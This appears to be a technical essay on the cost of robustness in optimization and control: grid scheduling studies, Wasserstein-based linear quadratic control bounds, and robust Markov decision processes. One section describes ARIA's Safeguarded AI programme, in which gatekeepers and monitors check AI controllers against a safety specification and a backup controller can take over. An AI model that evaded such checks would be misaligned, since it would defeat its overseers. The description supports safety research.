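If a line that can carry 20 MW connects the two towns, the cheapest robust plan keeps 120 MW running in each, or 240 MW in total, because either town can import the last 20 MW it needs. An operator who follows a rule of "forecast plus 20 percent" also runs 240 MW, but the rule doesn't specify where. If all the spare capacity is in the northern town and demand rises in the southern one, 20 MW of demand there goes unmet. A stricter rule, under which each town holds 40 MW of spare capacity, prevents the blackout but keeps 280 MW running. The robust plan is as safe as the stricter rule and €400 cheaper.

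*Adaptive Robust Optimization for the Security Constrained Unit Commitment Problem* (Bertsimas, Litvinov, Sun, Zhao and Zheng, 2013) compares two-stage robust schedules for the New England grid with the operator's traditional method of adjusting reserve requirements. The grid had 312 generating units, 174 loads and 2,816 nodes. With a suitable uncertainty budget, the robust schedules cost less on average, and their costs varied much less across simulated outcomes. They also incurred smaller penalties for failing to meet demand or violating other limits.

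A larger budget means committing more plants, which costs money every day but lowers the penalties on bad days. Average cost is therefore lowest when the budget is just large enough to prevent most of the expensive shortages. If errors at the 174 loads were independent, the exponential bound for linear constraints implies that protecting against about 40 of them would keep the risk under 1 percent. But a cold spell raises demand at nearly all the loads at once, so a budget of 40 would then be too small.

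Forghani, Reichenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the same question on a larger scale, for building a grid instead of running one for a day. In *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion*, they planned generators, storage and transmission lines for Germany and its neighbours, represented as 25 regions. They were uncertain which lines would fail, when, and for how long. Protecting against every combination of failures would be very expensive, so they minimized investment cost plus a threshold that operating cost should stay below with a chosen probability. They drew thousands of possible outage histories and hedged against the most severe.

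They compared the robust plans with a deterministic plan, which assumed every line would always work, and a reserve-margin rule, which required each region to have enough dependable capacity of its own to exceed peak demand. In 1,000 simulated outage histories, both the robust plans and the margin rule nearly eliminated involuntary loss of power. The robust plans' mean cost was within 0.2 percent of the deterministic plan's and about 4.5 percent below the margin rule's. The robust plans achieved this mostly by changing the type and location of equipment, for example by spreading storage across the network, and added little capacity.

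Robustness can therefore save money compared with a crude margin, but how much depends on how wasteful the margin was. The 0.2 percent figure is also probably optimistic. Forghani and colleagues assume that lines fail independently of each other and of the weather, so in their model several lines fail at once only by coincidence, not because a storm hit them all. They also assume that the operator knows each outage history in full when deciding how to run the system, which makes every plan that relies on storage look better than it would be in practice.

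### How much caution costs in other recent studies

Mahmutoğulları and Ergun tested robust schedules on a North Sea system with 3,406 buses and 3,945 generators in eight countries. They set the uncertainty budget for renewable output at its maximum, because one weather system can reduce the output of wind farms everywhere. They allowed demand errors at no more than 15 percent of the loads, because they thought demand forecasts were much less likely to all be wrong at once. They also allowed for the failure of one converter station, which would cut off the undersea lines connected to it. Deterministic schedules, which ignore these errors, did very badly in the worst case, but this result doesn't show how much robustness costs on an ordinary day.

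Their comparison of two market designs bears more directly on world models. In the existing European design, an offshore wind farm belongs to the price zone of the nearest country. The day-ahead market treats the cable that brings its power ashore as internal to that zone and ignores the cable's limited capacity. A robust schedule under this design doesn't prepare for the loss of the cable, because the loss looks the same as normal operation in the model. When offshore hubs have their own zones, the market can buy reserves for this failure. Day-ahead costs rise, but total costs fall by up to 21 percent, depending on the season and the level of uncertainty. Enlarging the uncertainty set can't substitute for this change, because the set can only contain failures that the model can represent.

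*Data-Driven Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Dispatch of Multi-Energy Microgrid* (2025) compared three scheduling methods on new data for a much smaller system, a local grid that supplies both electricity and heat. Stochastic scheduling, which minimizes the average cost over a list of scenarios with given probabilities, made a profit of $592.65. Distributionally robust scheduling, which guards against errors in those probabilities, made $590.97. Ordinary robust scheduling lost $440.19.

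| Method | Net cost | Chance of shedding electrical load | Expected electricity and heat not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | −$592.65 | 8.7% | 22.67 kWh |
| Distributionally robust | −$590.97 | 0.3% | 0.62 kWh |
| Robust | $440.19 | 0 | 0 |

For $1.68, the operator can avoid almost all the shortages. Removing the last 0.62 kilowatt-hours of shortage costs another $1,031, or about $1,660 per kilowatt-hour. Distributional robustness is cheap here because the operator has a decent estimate of the probabilities and only has to allow for small errors in it. An AI system that must be safe in *every* plausible model is like the third operator, who also has to pay to remove the last fraction of a kilowatt-hour.

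Whether even mild caution saves money depends on how demand changes. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) compared learned rules for switching generators on in a small test system. When demand resembled the training data, the distributionally robust rule shed no load but had the highest total cost, $6,709. When demand shifted to around the level that requires a second generator, the same rule had the lowest total cost, $8,726, which was 20.8 percent below that of a conventionally trained rule.

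More caution doesn't always bring more protection. *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (2025) uses a standard 24-bus test grid to study cutting power to prevent wildfires. Raising the robustness level from 0.75 to 0.99 lowered the simulated cost from $265,000 to about $262,000 in all four settings, but at 0.999 the cost returned to $265,000 in two of them. In *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators*, total cost rises smoothly with the adversary's budget and then levels off. Such budgets tend to produce this pattern because the adversary attacks the most damaging places first, so each further unit of budget can do less harm.

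Robustness was more expensive where the planner moved every uncertain number against the plan at once. *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation* (2026) designed a clean-energy system this way. Moving each number by a tenth of its standard deviation raised the plan's expected cost by 3.0 percent, and moving it by a fifth raised it by 6.5 percent. Small shifts add up when they all go in the bad direction. If 1,000 equally important numbers had independent errors, shifting each by a tenth of its standard deviation would put their sum more than three of its own standard deviations from its estimate.

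*A Robust Optimization Framework for Flexible Industrial Energy Scheduling* (2025) found an even higher price at a cement plant that scheduled its own energy use. At one setting of the trade-off between average and worst-case cost, the robust schedule had an expected cost of €266.80, 55 percent more than the deterministic schedule's €171.60. At another setting, robustness lowered the worst-case cost by only 2 percent, from €1,248.00 to €1,221.60. The price was perhaps higher because a single plant has few ways to rearrange its operations, whereas a planner with 25 regions can move storage between them.

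### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

All these schedules come from optimization software whose model an engineer can inspect. Grids may soon need controllers that are harder to check. Britain expects to connect millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade, and directing them all centrally would take too much computation and communication. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to coordinate, could manage that many devices. But according to the University of Oxford, grid operators have not adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees.

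ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to supply such guarantees. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan from early 2024 was to demonstrate that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which check what an AI proposes against a world model and a safety specification, as in the guaranteed safe AI framework. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

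ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples of what ARIA wanted from its applications call. The call (ARIA, 2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams and announced a second phase worth £8.4 million. One of the funded projects is SAGEflex at Oxford, which combines Professor Morstyn's work on power systems with Jakob Foerster's on multi-agent learning. According to the University of Oxford (2025), the project aims to give operators enough confidence in safeguarded learning systems to use them on Britain's grid. Other teams work on medicines. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built models of how it works. AstraZeneca and the University of Birmingham have a project running from January 2025 to November 2027, according to the university's *Safeguarded AI TA3* page.

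ARIA later changed course. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. ARIA first moved the £18 million set aside for machine-learning research to verification tools, then dropped the second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. It had designed the applications work partly on the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and it now considers that hypothesis false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

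The first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end, and ARIA is considering extensions for a few. Energy dispatch and transmission planning still appear in the revised thesis, but only as examples of possible later uses for the tools. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections that power grids and other infrastructure depend on. The firewall would make a grid safer but would not schedule its power plants.

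The programme has not yet measured the price of robustness for a grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists a method for coordinating large populations of devices under network constraints, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilize the grid's frequency by limiting their power use. It does not compare a safeguarded controller with current dispatch. The page also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could save $270 billion in network reinforcement worldwide by 2040, but that figure estimates the value of flexible devices with or without a gatekeeper.

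Ammann's thesis describes one design that would limit the loss, in which a monitor watches the main controller and a backup controller can take over. On a grid, the backup could be today's dispatch method. If the verifier were so strict that it rejected everything the AI proposed, the operator would forgo the savings from the AI and pay for the checking, but the grid would run as it does now.

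## Controlling a linear system from a limited sample of disturbances

A planner who builds the uncertainty set from a sample of past disturbances can shrink the set as the sample grows, which should lower the price of robustness. Theorists have worked out how fast this happens for linear quadratic control, a standard method for keeping a system near a target by applying corrections at regular intervals.

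The state xₜ lists what matters about the system at time t, such as the position and speed of a cart. It changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where uₜ is the correction, wₜ is a random disturbance, and the matrices A and B describe how the system responds. This equation is the "linear" part. The "quadratic" part is the cost, which adds up weighted squares of the deviations from the target and of the corrections, so being two metres off costs four times as much as being one metre off. A designer who knows the distribution of the disturbances can compute the best controller (the usual word for a policy in this field) exactly.

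Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a designer who knows how the system responds but has only N recorded sequences of disturbances. The designer uses distributionally robust optimization, with an uncertainty set that extends a distance ρ from the sample. Their price of robustness is the gap between the true costs of the robust controller and the oracle controller.

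They measure the distance between distributions with the *Wasserstein distance*. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the cost of moving a pile of mass from one shape to another. In the version used here, moving a unit of probability costs the square of the distance it travels, and the Wasserstein distance is the square root of the lowest total cost. With ρ = 0.1, an imaginary adversary can shift every recorded disturbance by 0.1, or shift one in a hundred of them by 1, since √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1. The set therefore allows disturbances larger than any on record if they are rare.

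### A bound on the extra cost

Suppose that the disturbances average zero, the controller's corrections are linear in its measurements, and the set contains the true distribution. Martin and Belgioioso prove that the robust controller's true cost then exceeds the oracle's by at most the fraction

2ρ(2b + ρ)a².

Here b is the standard deviation of the recorded disturbances in the direction where they vary most, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix. The quantity 1/a² is the true variance of the disturbances in the direction where they vary least, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix.

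The proof uses the fact that the expected cost depends on the distribution only through its variances and covariances. Moving a distribution by ρ changes its standard deviation in any direction by at most ρ. If the standard deviation rises from b to b + ρ, the variance rises by (b + ρ)² − b² = ρ(2b + ρ). The true distribution and the adversary's choice may lie on opposite sides of the sample, so their variances can differ by twice that amount. Multiplying this difference by a² expresses it as a fraction of the true cost. This limits how much the *oracle* controller's cost can rise under any distribution in the set. The robust controller's worst case is no higher than the oracle controller's, because the designer chose the controller with the lowest worst case. The robust controller's true cost is no higher than its worst case, because the true distribution is in the set.

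With a = b = 1, the bound gives:

| Radius ρ | Extra cost over the oracle, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 1 | 600% |

While ρ is small compared with 2b, the bound grows almost in proportion to ρ. When ρ is much larger than 2b, the ρ² term dominates, and doubling ρ roughly quadruples the bound. The bound also depends heavily on a. If the disturbances in one direction have a true variance of only 0.01, a² is 100, and the bound at ρ = 0.01 rises from 4 to 402 percent.

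These figures are upper limits, and the actual loss can be much smaller, because the bound doesn't distinguish errors that affect the choice of controller from harmless ones. If every disturbance turned out to be twice as large as in the sample, every controller's cost would quadruple but their ranking would stay the same, so the designer would lose nothing by not knowing. (Congestion that slows all of Chicago's roads together similarly does little to change which route is best.) Only errors about the relative sizes of different disturbances, and the correlations between them, can lead to the wrong controller.

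### How many samples the guarantee needs

The bound holds only if the radius ρ is large enough for the set to contain the true distribution. With N samples, the required radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where d is the number of random quantities in each recorded sequence, so the number of samples needed grows as ρ^(−d). When the designer will tolerate only a small extra cost, the permitted radius is proportional to that cost, so halving the tolerance multiplies the number of samples needed by 2ᵈ.

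In Martin and Belgioioso's example, the system runs for five time steps and they give d as 14, but the variables they list total 15: two for the initial state, eight for the four later disturbances to position and speed, and five for measurement errors. With d = 15, halving the tolerance takes 32,768 times as many samples, rather than the 16,384 times implied by d = 14.

The sample requirement is impractical even in the starting case. For a tolerance of 10 percent with a = b = 1, the radius must be about 0.025, and the part of the requirement that depends on the radius exceeds 10²⁸. The theorem does not specify the other constants. Running the system for longer increases the requirement, because each time step adds three random quantities. Over ten steps, halving the tolerance would take about a billion times as many samples.

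### When a little robustness helps

Martin and Belgioioso simulated this system with normally distributed disturbances. The controller sees only a noisy measurement of the position and acts by changing the speed. They used between 50 and 50,000 samples and radii from 0.0001 to 2, and repeated the experiment on ten independent sets of samples.

With 50 or 100 samples, a little robustness lowered the true cost. The best-estimate controller had overfitted the sample, an instance of the optimizer's curse, and hedging partly corrected for this. With larger samples there was less overfitting to correct, and the true cost rose steadily with the radius. At large radii, the sample hardly affects the controller, because the adversary puts nearly all of its allowance into whichever disturbance costs the most. The loss therefore levelled off at about the same value for every sample size.

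The simulated losses stayed below the bound, often even when the set was too small to contain the true distribution. With plenty of data and ρ above about 0.01, they grew at nearly the same rate as the bound. These results are encouraging, but they don't test the guarantee, because the theorem assumes disturbances with thinner tails than the normal distribution and far more samples than anyone could collect.

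Al Taha and Bitar (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets*, found a similar pattern in a system that ran for ten steps, with only 23 recorded disturbance sequences to learn from. When successive disturbances were uncorrelated, every robust design they tried beat the best-estimate controller at some radius, but at large radii the controller that minimized worst-case cost over a Wasserstein set did worse than the best-estimate controller. Another design matched the best controller for the true distribution, partly by luck, because as its radius grows it turns into a textbook controller that happens to be optimal for uncorrelated disturbances.

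A small amount of robustness usually lowers average reward very little, because the best-estimate decision is at a smooth maximum of estimated reward, where small changes in the decision have almost no effect. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) shows this for a general class of problems. A robustness parameter of size δ lowers the variance of the reward on new data by an amount proportional to δ, while the resulting bias changes the mean reward only in proportion to δ². The mean also has terms proportional to δ, but these shrink as 1/n with the sample size n, so any gain in average performance from a small δ should fade as data accumulate.

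The designer in these studies knows A and B. When the designer has to estimate them too, ignoring the uncertainty can be the better choice. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) analyzed a designer who fits a model to data and then treats it as the truth. The loss relative to the optimal controller grows with the square of the error in the model's parameters. An earlier method that allowed for model error had a guarantee that grew in proportion to the error, which is worse when the error is small. If the constants were equal, an error of 0.01 would give a bound of 0.0001 for the designer who ignores model error and 0.01 for the one who allows for it. Both figures are upper bounds, so the controller that allows for error may lose less than 0.01.

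### Getting around the dimension problem

Kuhn and colleagues call the dimension problem fundamental. No Wasserstein set around the sample can both reliably contain the true distribution and shrink much faster than N^(−1/d). But they point out that a robust decision can keep its guarantee even when the set doesn't contain the true distribution, as with the empty ellipsoid for linear programs.

*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) used this to prove a much better rate. For a broad class of losses, and under conditions on the true distribution, a radius of order 1/√N is enough to ensure that, with high probability, the true expected loss of every decision under consideration is at most its worst-case loss over the set plus a remainder of order 1/N. Halving the radius takes four times as many samples, whatever the dimension. The rate improves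 because the set no longer has to contain the true distribution. The worst-case loss only has to exceed the sample average by enough to cover the sampling error for the losses in question. Blanchet and colleagues had already reached the 1/√N rate, but mostly as a limit for very large samples. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) obtains results for finite samples without one of Gao's main conditions on the true distribution.

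In linear quadratic control, the huge sample requirement seems avoidable for a simpler reason. The cost depends only on the covariance matrix, which has 120 distinct entries for 15 random quantities, and the error in a sample covariance typically shrinks as 1/√N. A designer who needs to bound only this cost can therefore build a set of covariance matrices, as Al Taha and Bitar do, and ignore the rest of the distribution.

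The faster rates apply only to losses fixed in advance, so they don't help a designer who has to guarantee safety under a measure of harm that nobody has specified yet. A set that must contain the true distribution for every possible purpose is still subject to the dimension problem.

Knowing that disturbances are independent also helps. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) splits the random quantities into independent groups and builds a set around each group. As the sample grows, these sets shrink faster than an ordinary Wasserstein set at the same confidence, and they avoid the dimension problem if each group is small enough.

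Independence also restricts the adversary. In an example from Kharitenko and colleagues, the cost is half the squared difference between two disturbances whose best estimate is zero. Suppose each has a mean square of at most 1. If the disturbances must be independent draws from one distribution, the worst expected cost is 1. If the adversary can link them, it can make the second always the opposite of the first, which raises the worst expected cost to 2. However, the set of independent distributions isn't convex, which makes the worst case hard to compute. Kharitenko and colleagues approximate it with a sequence of easier problems, but their main convergence result is for losses that are concave in the disturbance, so it doesn't cover a quadratic cost, which is convex.

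### Learning during the run

If one unknown distribution produces every disturbance, early disturbances carry information about later ones. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2026) uses this in a simulated sale of one million shares over 20 periods. The seller's best estimate is that the price will not drift up or down. The seller may also buy shares or sell short.

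The paper compares three policies. One treats the best estimate as correct, one minimizes the worst-case cost, and one minimizes the worst-case regret, measured against an oracle given the distribution but not the individual price changes. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

| Policy | Cost under the best estimate | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 112.5 | 264.2 | 1,385.9 |
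| Lowest worst-case cost | 116.6 | 116.6 | 1,541.7 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 223.6 | 490.4 | 438.2 |

Minimizing the worst-case cost adds only 3.6 percent to the cost under the best estimate and cuts the worst case by 56 percent. But this policy follows a fixed schedule, so the seller misses large profits if the price drifts steadily. The policy that minimizes regret starts out like the best-estimate policy, then adjusts its trades according to the average price change so far. It cuts the worst-case regret by more than two thirds. Fiechtner and Blanchet call the accompanying rise in costs comparatively modest, which is fair relative to the regret it avoids, but the cost under the best estimate almost doubles. A designer mainly worried about a disaster would do better with the second policy.

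### Choosing the radius in practice

A designer can't compute the best radius without knowing the true distribution. Al Taha and Bitar recommend estimating the best radius by testing candidates on data not used in the design. Their comparisons between methods use the radius that performed best under the true distribution, so the results show what each method could achieve with perfect tuning.

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, tried several ways of setting the radius from data, including one that calibrates a learned radius on separate tasks to reach 95 percent coverage. In simulated portfolio problems, the four main methods gave:

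| How the radius was set | Average radius | Sets containing the truth | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling the data | 0.029 | 0% | 0.00329 |
| Learned | 0.130 | 81% | 0.00329 |
| Learned, then calibrated | 0.138 | 95% | 0.00329 |
| Fixed | 1.119 | 100% | 0.00329 |

The coverage figures use an approximate measure of distance, and about a third of the distance calculations did not fully converge. Sets that apparently never contained the truth still led to decisions as good as those from sets that always did. The true cost never exceeded the worst-case cost computed in advance, whichever method was used to set the radius.

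In a second experiment, a shop had to order stock before knowing demand. Guo found that average radii from 10 to 27 all led to the same orders, because in this problem a larger radius only adds a constant to the worst-case cost. Regret depended instead on the best-estimate distribution at the center of the set. It was 0.68 with the raw sample at the center and 1.22 with a learned prediction, even though the calibrated sets around the prediction contained the true distribution more often.

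Calibration also needs data. On real share returns, Guo had only 12 past periods for calibration. At 95 percent confidence, the rule sets the radius at the 13th smallest error, but there are only 12 errors, so the radius is infinite. A finite radius would require at least 19 periods.

Coverage is harder to maintain when the process changes. Guo changed the process abruptly partway through a run of 1,500 steps, and a radius calibrated once covered the truth at only 59 percent of the steps. A radius that kept adjusting to recent errors covered it at 95 percent, but took 123 observations to recover from the change.

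*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) observes that most existing guarantees require the radius to go to zero as the sample grows. In those guarantees, robustness serves to prevent overfitting, which more data also reduces. But if future disturbances may come from a distribution 0.1 away from the one that produced the sample, the radius must stay at least 0.1 however much data the designer collects. With a = b = 1, Martin and Belgioioso's bound then allows an extra cost of up to 42 percent, even with unlimited data.

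## Planning over many steps when transition probabilities are uncertain

Martin and Belgioioso's designer is unsure only about the disturbances, but a designer who plans with a Markov decision process is often unsure about the transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy may be very sensitive to these probabilities and that estimates of them are often far from accurate. An error in them also does more damage the longer the agent acts, because it applies at every step.

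Suppose that an agent can follow a route that pays 1 per step forever. Each step into the future reduces a reward's worth by a discount factor of 0.99, so the route is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The best-estimate model says that the agent always stays on the route. The designer allows for a probability of up to σ, at each step, that the agent falls into a worthless state and never gets out. The guaranteed value V then satisfies V = 1 + 0.99(1 − σ)V, which gives

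V = 1 / (1 − 0.99(1 − σ)).

The worst-case value of the best-estimate agent's route is 100 at σ = 0, about 50 at 1 percent and about 34 at 2 percent. Another route gives a guaranteed reward of 0.4 per step and is worth 40. Until σ reaches about 1.5 percent, the robust agent takes the same route as the best-estimate agent and loses nothing. Above that, it takes the guaranteed route and loses 60 if the best estimate was right.

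The agent's planning horizon determines how much doubt it takes to trigger the switch:

| Discount factor | Value with no hazard | Guaranteed value with a 1% hazard | Hazard at which the agent switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 16.7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 0.15% |

In every row, an agent that switches routes loses 60 percent of the best-estimate value. But an agent that plans about 1,000 steps ahead gives up the better route at a hazard one-hundredth the size of the hazard that makes an agent planning 10 steps ahead switch.

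*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) derives a general formula for how fast the guaranteed value drops as the uncertainty set grows. The formula averages the value lost at a single step when the set grows slightly over the states the agent visits in the worst case, then multiplies by γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99. On the first route, the agent loses about 100 if it falls, so the guaranteed value initially drops by 99 × 100 = 9,900 per unit of σ, or about 1 for the first hundredth of a percentage point.

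The loss of 60 also depends on the designer doubting one route more than the other. If the same hazard threatened both, their guaranteed values would shrink in the same proportion. The first route would still have the higher guaranteed value, so the robust agent would lose nothing at any σ.

### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui developed the general theory separately, and both published it in journals in 2005. An ordinary MDP has one distribution over next states for each state s and action a. A *robust MDP* has a set U(s, a) of them, and an imaginary adversary, usually called nature, picks the worst. The best guaranteed value of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

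V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′)V(s′) },

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Replacing the minimum with the best-estimate average gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

A planner can solve either equation by value iteration, which starts with V = 0 everywhere and repeatedly updates the values by putting the current ones into the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold.

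The minimum is often easy to compute. Take a set of radius σ in *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. To find the minimum, move σ of the probability from the best next states to the worst one. If the next state is worth 100 with probability 0.7, 60 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.1, the average is 82. With σ = 0.1, the guaranteed average is 72. For sets based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) found that the robust calculation has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one, and concluded that a planner can add robustness "at practically no extra computing cost".

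### Why nature gets to choose separately at each step

The equation relies on a property that Iyengar calls *rectangularity*, which means that the worst distribution for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. One number per state is then enough to summarize the agent's future, so the planner can compare actions one state at a time.

But the designer often has reason to think that errors in the transition probabilities are linked. Suppose that a drone earns 100 if it delivers a parcel and returns, while a van is certain to earn 70. A steady wind will be behind the drone on one leg and against it on the other, but nobody knows which. The drone completes every leg flown with the wind and 80 percent of legs flown against it, so it earns 80 on average in either case. A rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, which no plausible model does, so the drone's guaranteed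 average falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64. The robust planner therefore sends the van, which earns 10 less than the drone would average in either wind direction.

Rectangularity also makes some kinds of learning useless. A drone that meets a headwind on the way out could expect a tailwind on the way home, but with a rectangular set, the headwind doesn't change the worst case for the return flight.

Sets estimated from data can have a similar fault. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) uses an observed history to build a region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then finds the policy with the best worst case over that region. Suppose a designer builds such a region from 1,000 separate sets, one for each state and action, and wants 95 percent confidence that every set contains its true parameters. The simplest safe rule is to give each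 set an error probability of 0.005 percent. This makes each set larger, and the worst case can still have the parameters in all 1,000 sets at their limits together, as in Soyster's method for linear programs.

Rectangularity does not lower the guaranteed value when the same transition probabilities are worst at every step. This is the case on the route with a reward of 1 per step, so its guaranteed value would be unchanged if the probabilities had to stay fixed across steps.

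### The computational cost of linking the errors

One way to restrict nature slightly is to make it choose the distributions for all the actions in a state together, before the agent acts. An uncertainty set with this restriction is called *s-rectangular*. For example, suppose a room has two doors, one leading to a payoff of 100 and the other to nothing. If nature can choose separately for each action, it puts nothing behind whichever door the agent picks, so the agent is guaranteed nothing. But if nature has to arrange both doors in advance, an agent that tosses a coin is guaranteed an average of 50.

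Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that s-rectangular uncertainty sets, which include sets that are rectangular for each state and action, are the only ones that remain tractable whatever the rewards are. Other sets need extra assumptions or a reformulation of the problem.

The links between errors that matter most for safety are also hard to compute with. If one fixed but unknown world model is true, the worst case should be a single model that applies at every step. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that, even with only two candidate models, it is NP-hard to find the best policy among those that pick a definite action based on the current state, so no known method is efficient on every such problem. If the agent can randomize, a search that improves the policy in small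 steps can get stuck at one that is better than all similar policies but not the best overall.

Checking a given policy is much easier. With a short list of models, a verifier can compute the policy's value in each and take the lowest. A designer could therefore find a policy by any convenient method and still get a sound guarantee for the listed models, but would not know how much a better search could have improved performance.

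Mannor, Mebel and Xu, in *Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty*, proposed a class of linked uncertainty sets meant to be less conservative than rectangular ones but still tractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* offers another compromise by making all the transition probabilities depend on a smaller number of uncertain factors. In a medical model, for instance, one factor might affect a patient's chances at every stage of a disease.

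In the drone problem, a simple solution of this kind is to add to the state a count of the headwinds that can still occur, which starts at one. If the headwind occurs on the way out, none can occur on the return, so the guarantee is 80 and the planner sends the drone. The count makes the problem rectangular again but enlarges the set of states.

### How much data a robust policy needs

Learning a robust policy from data may also require more samples than learning an ordinary one. This requirement is separate from the loss of 60 in the route example, which the agent incurs even if it computes the robust policy perfectly. The designer chose σ in advance, so unlimited data from the best-estimate model would not reduce that loss.

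*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how many samples a learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable. The learner has a simulator of the best-estimate model, which can draw a next state for any state and action. It estimates each transition probability from its frequency in the samples, puts a set of radius σ around each estimate and runs robust value iteration.

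With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, ordinary learning takes SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. With total variation sets, robust learning takes

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, σ} · ε²),

and Shi and colleagues proved that no method can do better. Robust learning therefore never needs more data than ordinary learning. Once σ exceeds 1 − γ, it needs less, by the factor σ/(1 − γ).

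They found nearly the opposite for sets based on *chi-squared divergence*, which divides each squared change in probability by the original probability and adds up the results. At a radius of about 1, robust learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as much data as ordinary learning, or 100 times as much when γ = 0.99. For much smaller or larger radii, their upper and lower bounds were far apart. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) repeated the total variation result and still listed tight bounds for broad families of sets as an open question.

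Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report sharper chi-squared bounds. The requirement is at least the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + σ/(1 − γ), and at most the ordinary one multiplied by 1 + max{√σ, σ}/(1 − γ). The 2023 upper bound was 100 times the ordinary requirement even for a tiny radius at γ = 0.99, whereas the new one falls to the ordinary requirement as the radius shrinks. The new lower bound also rules out any saving. For γ = 0.99, the formulas give these multiples of the ordinary requirement:

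| Radius σ | Total variation | Chi-squared, at least | Chi-squared, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 51 | 72 |
| 10 | not possible | 1,001 | 1,001 |

The same radius represents different amounts of uncertainty in the two measures, so the table shows how each requirement grows but not which kind of set a designer should prefer.

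Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller data requirement under total variation to the narrower range of guaranteed values. On the route that gives a reward of 1 per step, setting σ = 0.1 lowers the guaranteed value from 100 to about 9. A sampling error in the chance of falling off the route then matters less, because the agent loses less value if it falls off. When Shi and colleagues write that robustness here comes "almost for free", they are referring to the number of samples. A larger σ reduces the data requirement partly by lowering the value the agent can guarantee. The accuracy standard also becomes looser in relative terms, since an error of 1 is 1 percent of a value of 100 but 11 percent of a value of 9.

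Chi-squared sets need more data because they magnify errors about rare events. The worst-case model in the set lowers the average value of the next state by √σ times that value's standard deviation, at least when σ is small enough. Suppose the next state is worth 100, except for a one-in-10,000 chance that it is worth nothing. The average is 99.99, and the standard deviation is about 1. With σ = 1, the guaranteed average is about 98.99. A learner whose sample misses the rare event will estimate both averages at 100. The ordinary estimate is then off by 0.01 and the robust one by 1.01, about a hundred times as much.

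### Disasters outside the best-estimate model

A chi-squared or KL set can't contain a model that gives positive probability to an outcome the best-estimate model rules out, because the divergence would be infinite. In the route example, the best-estimate model gives falling zero probability, so the set contains only that model, however large the radius. The guaranteed value stays at 100 and the robust agent never switches, so robustness sacrifices no value but provides no protection. A total variation set includes models in which the agent falls, provided that the worthless state is on the designer's list of states.

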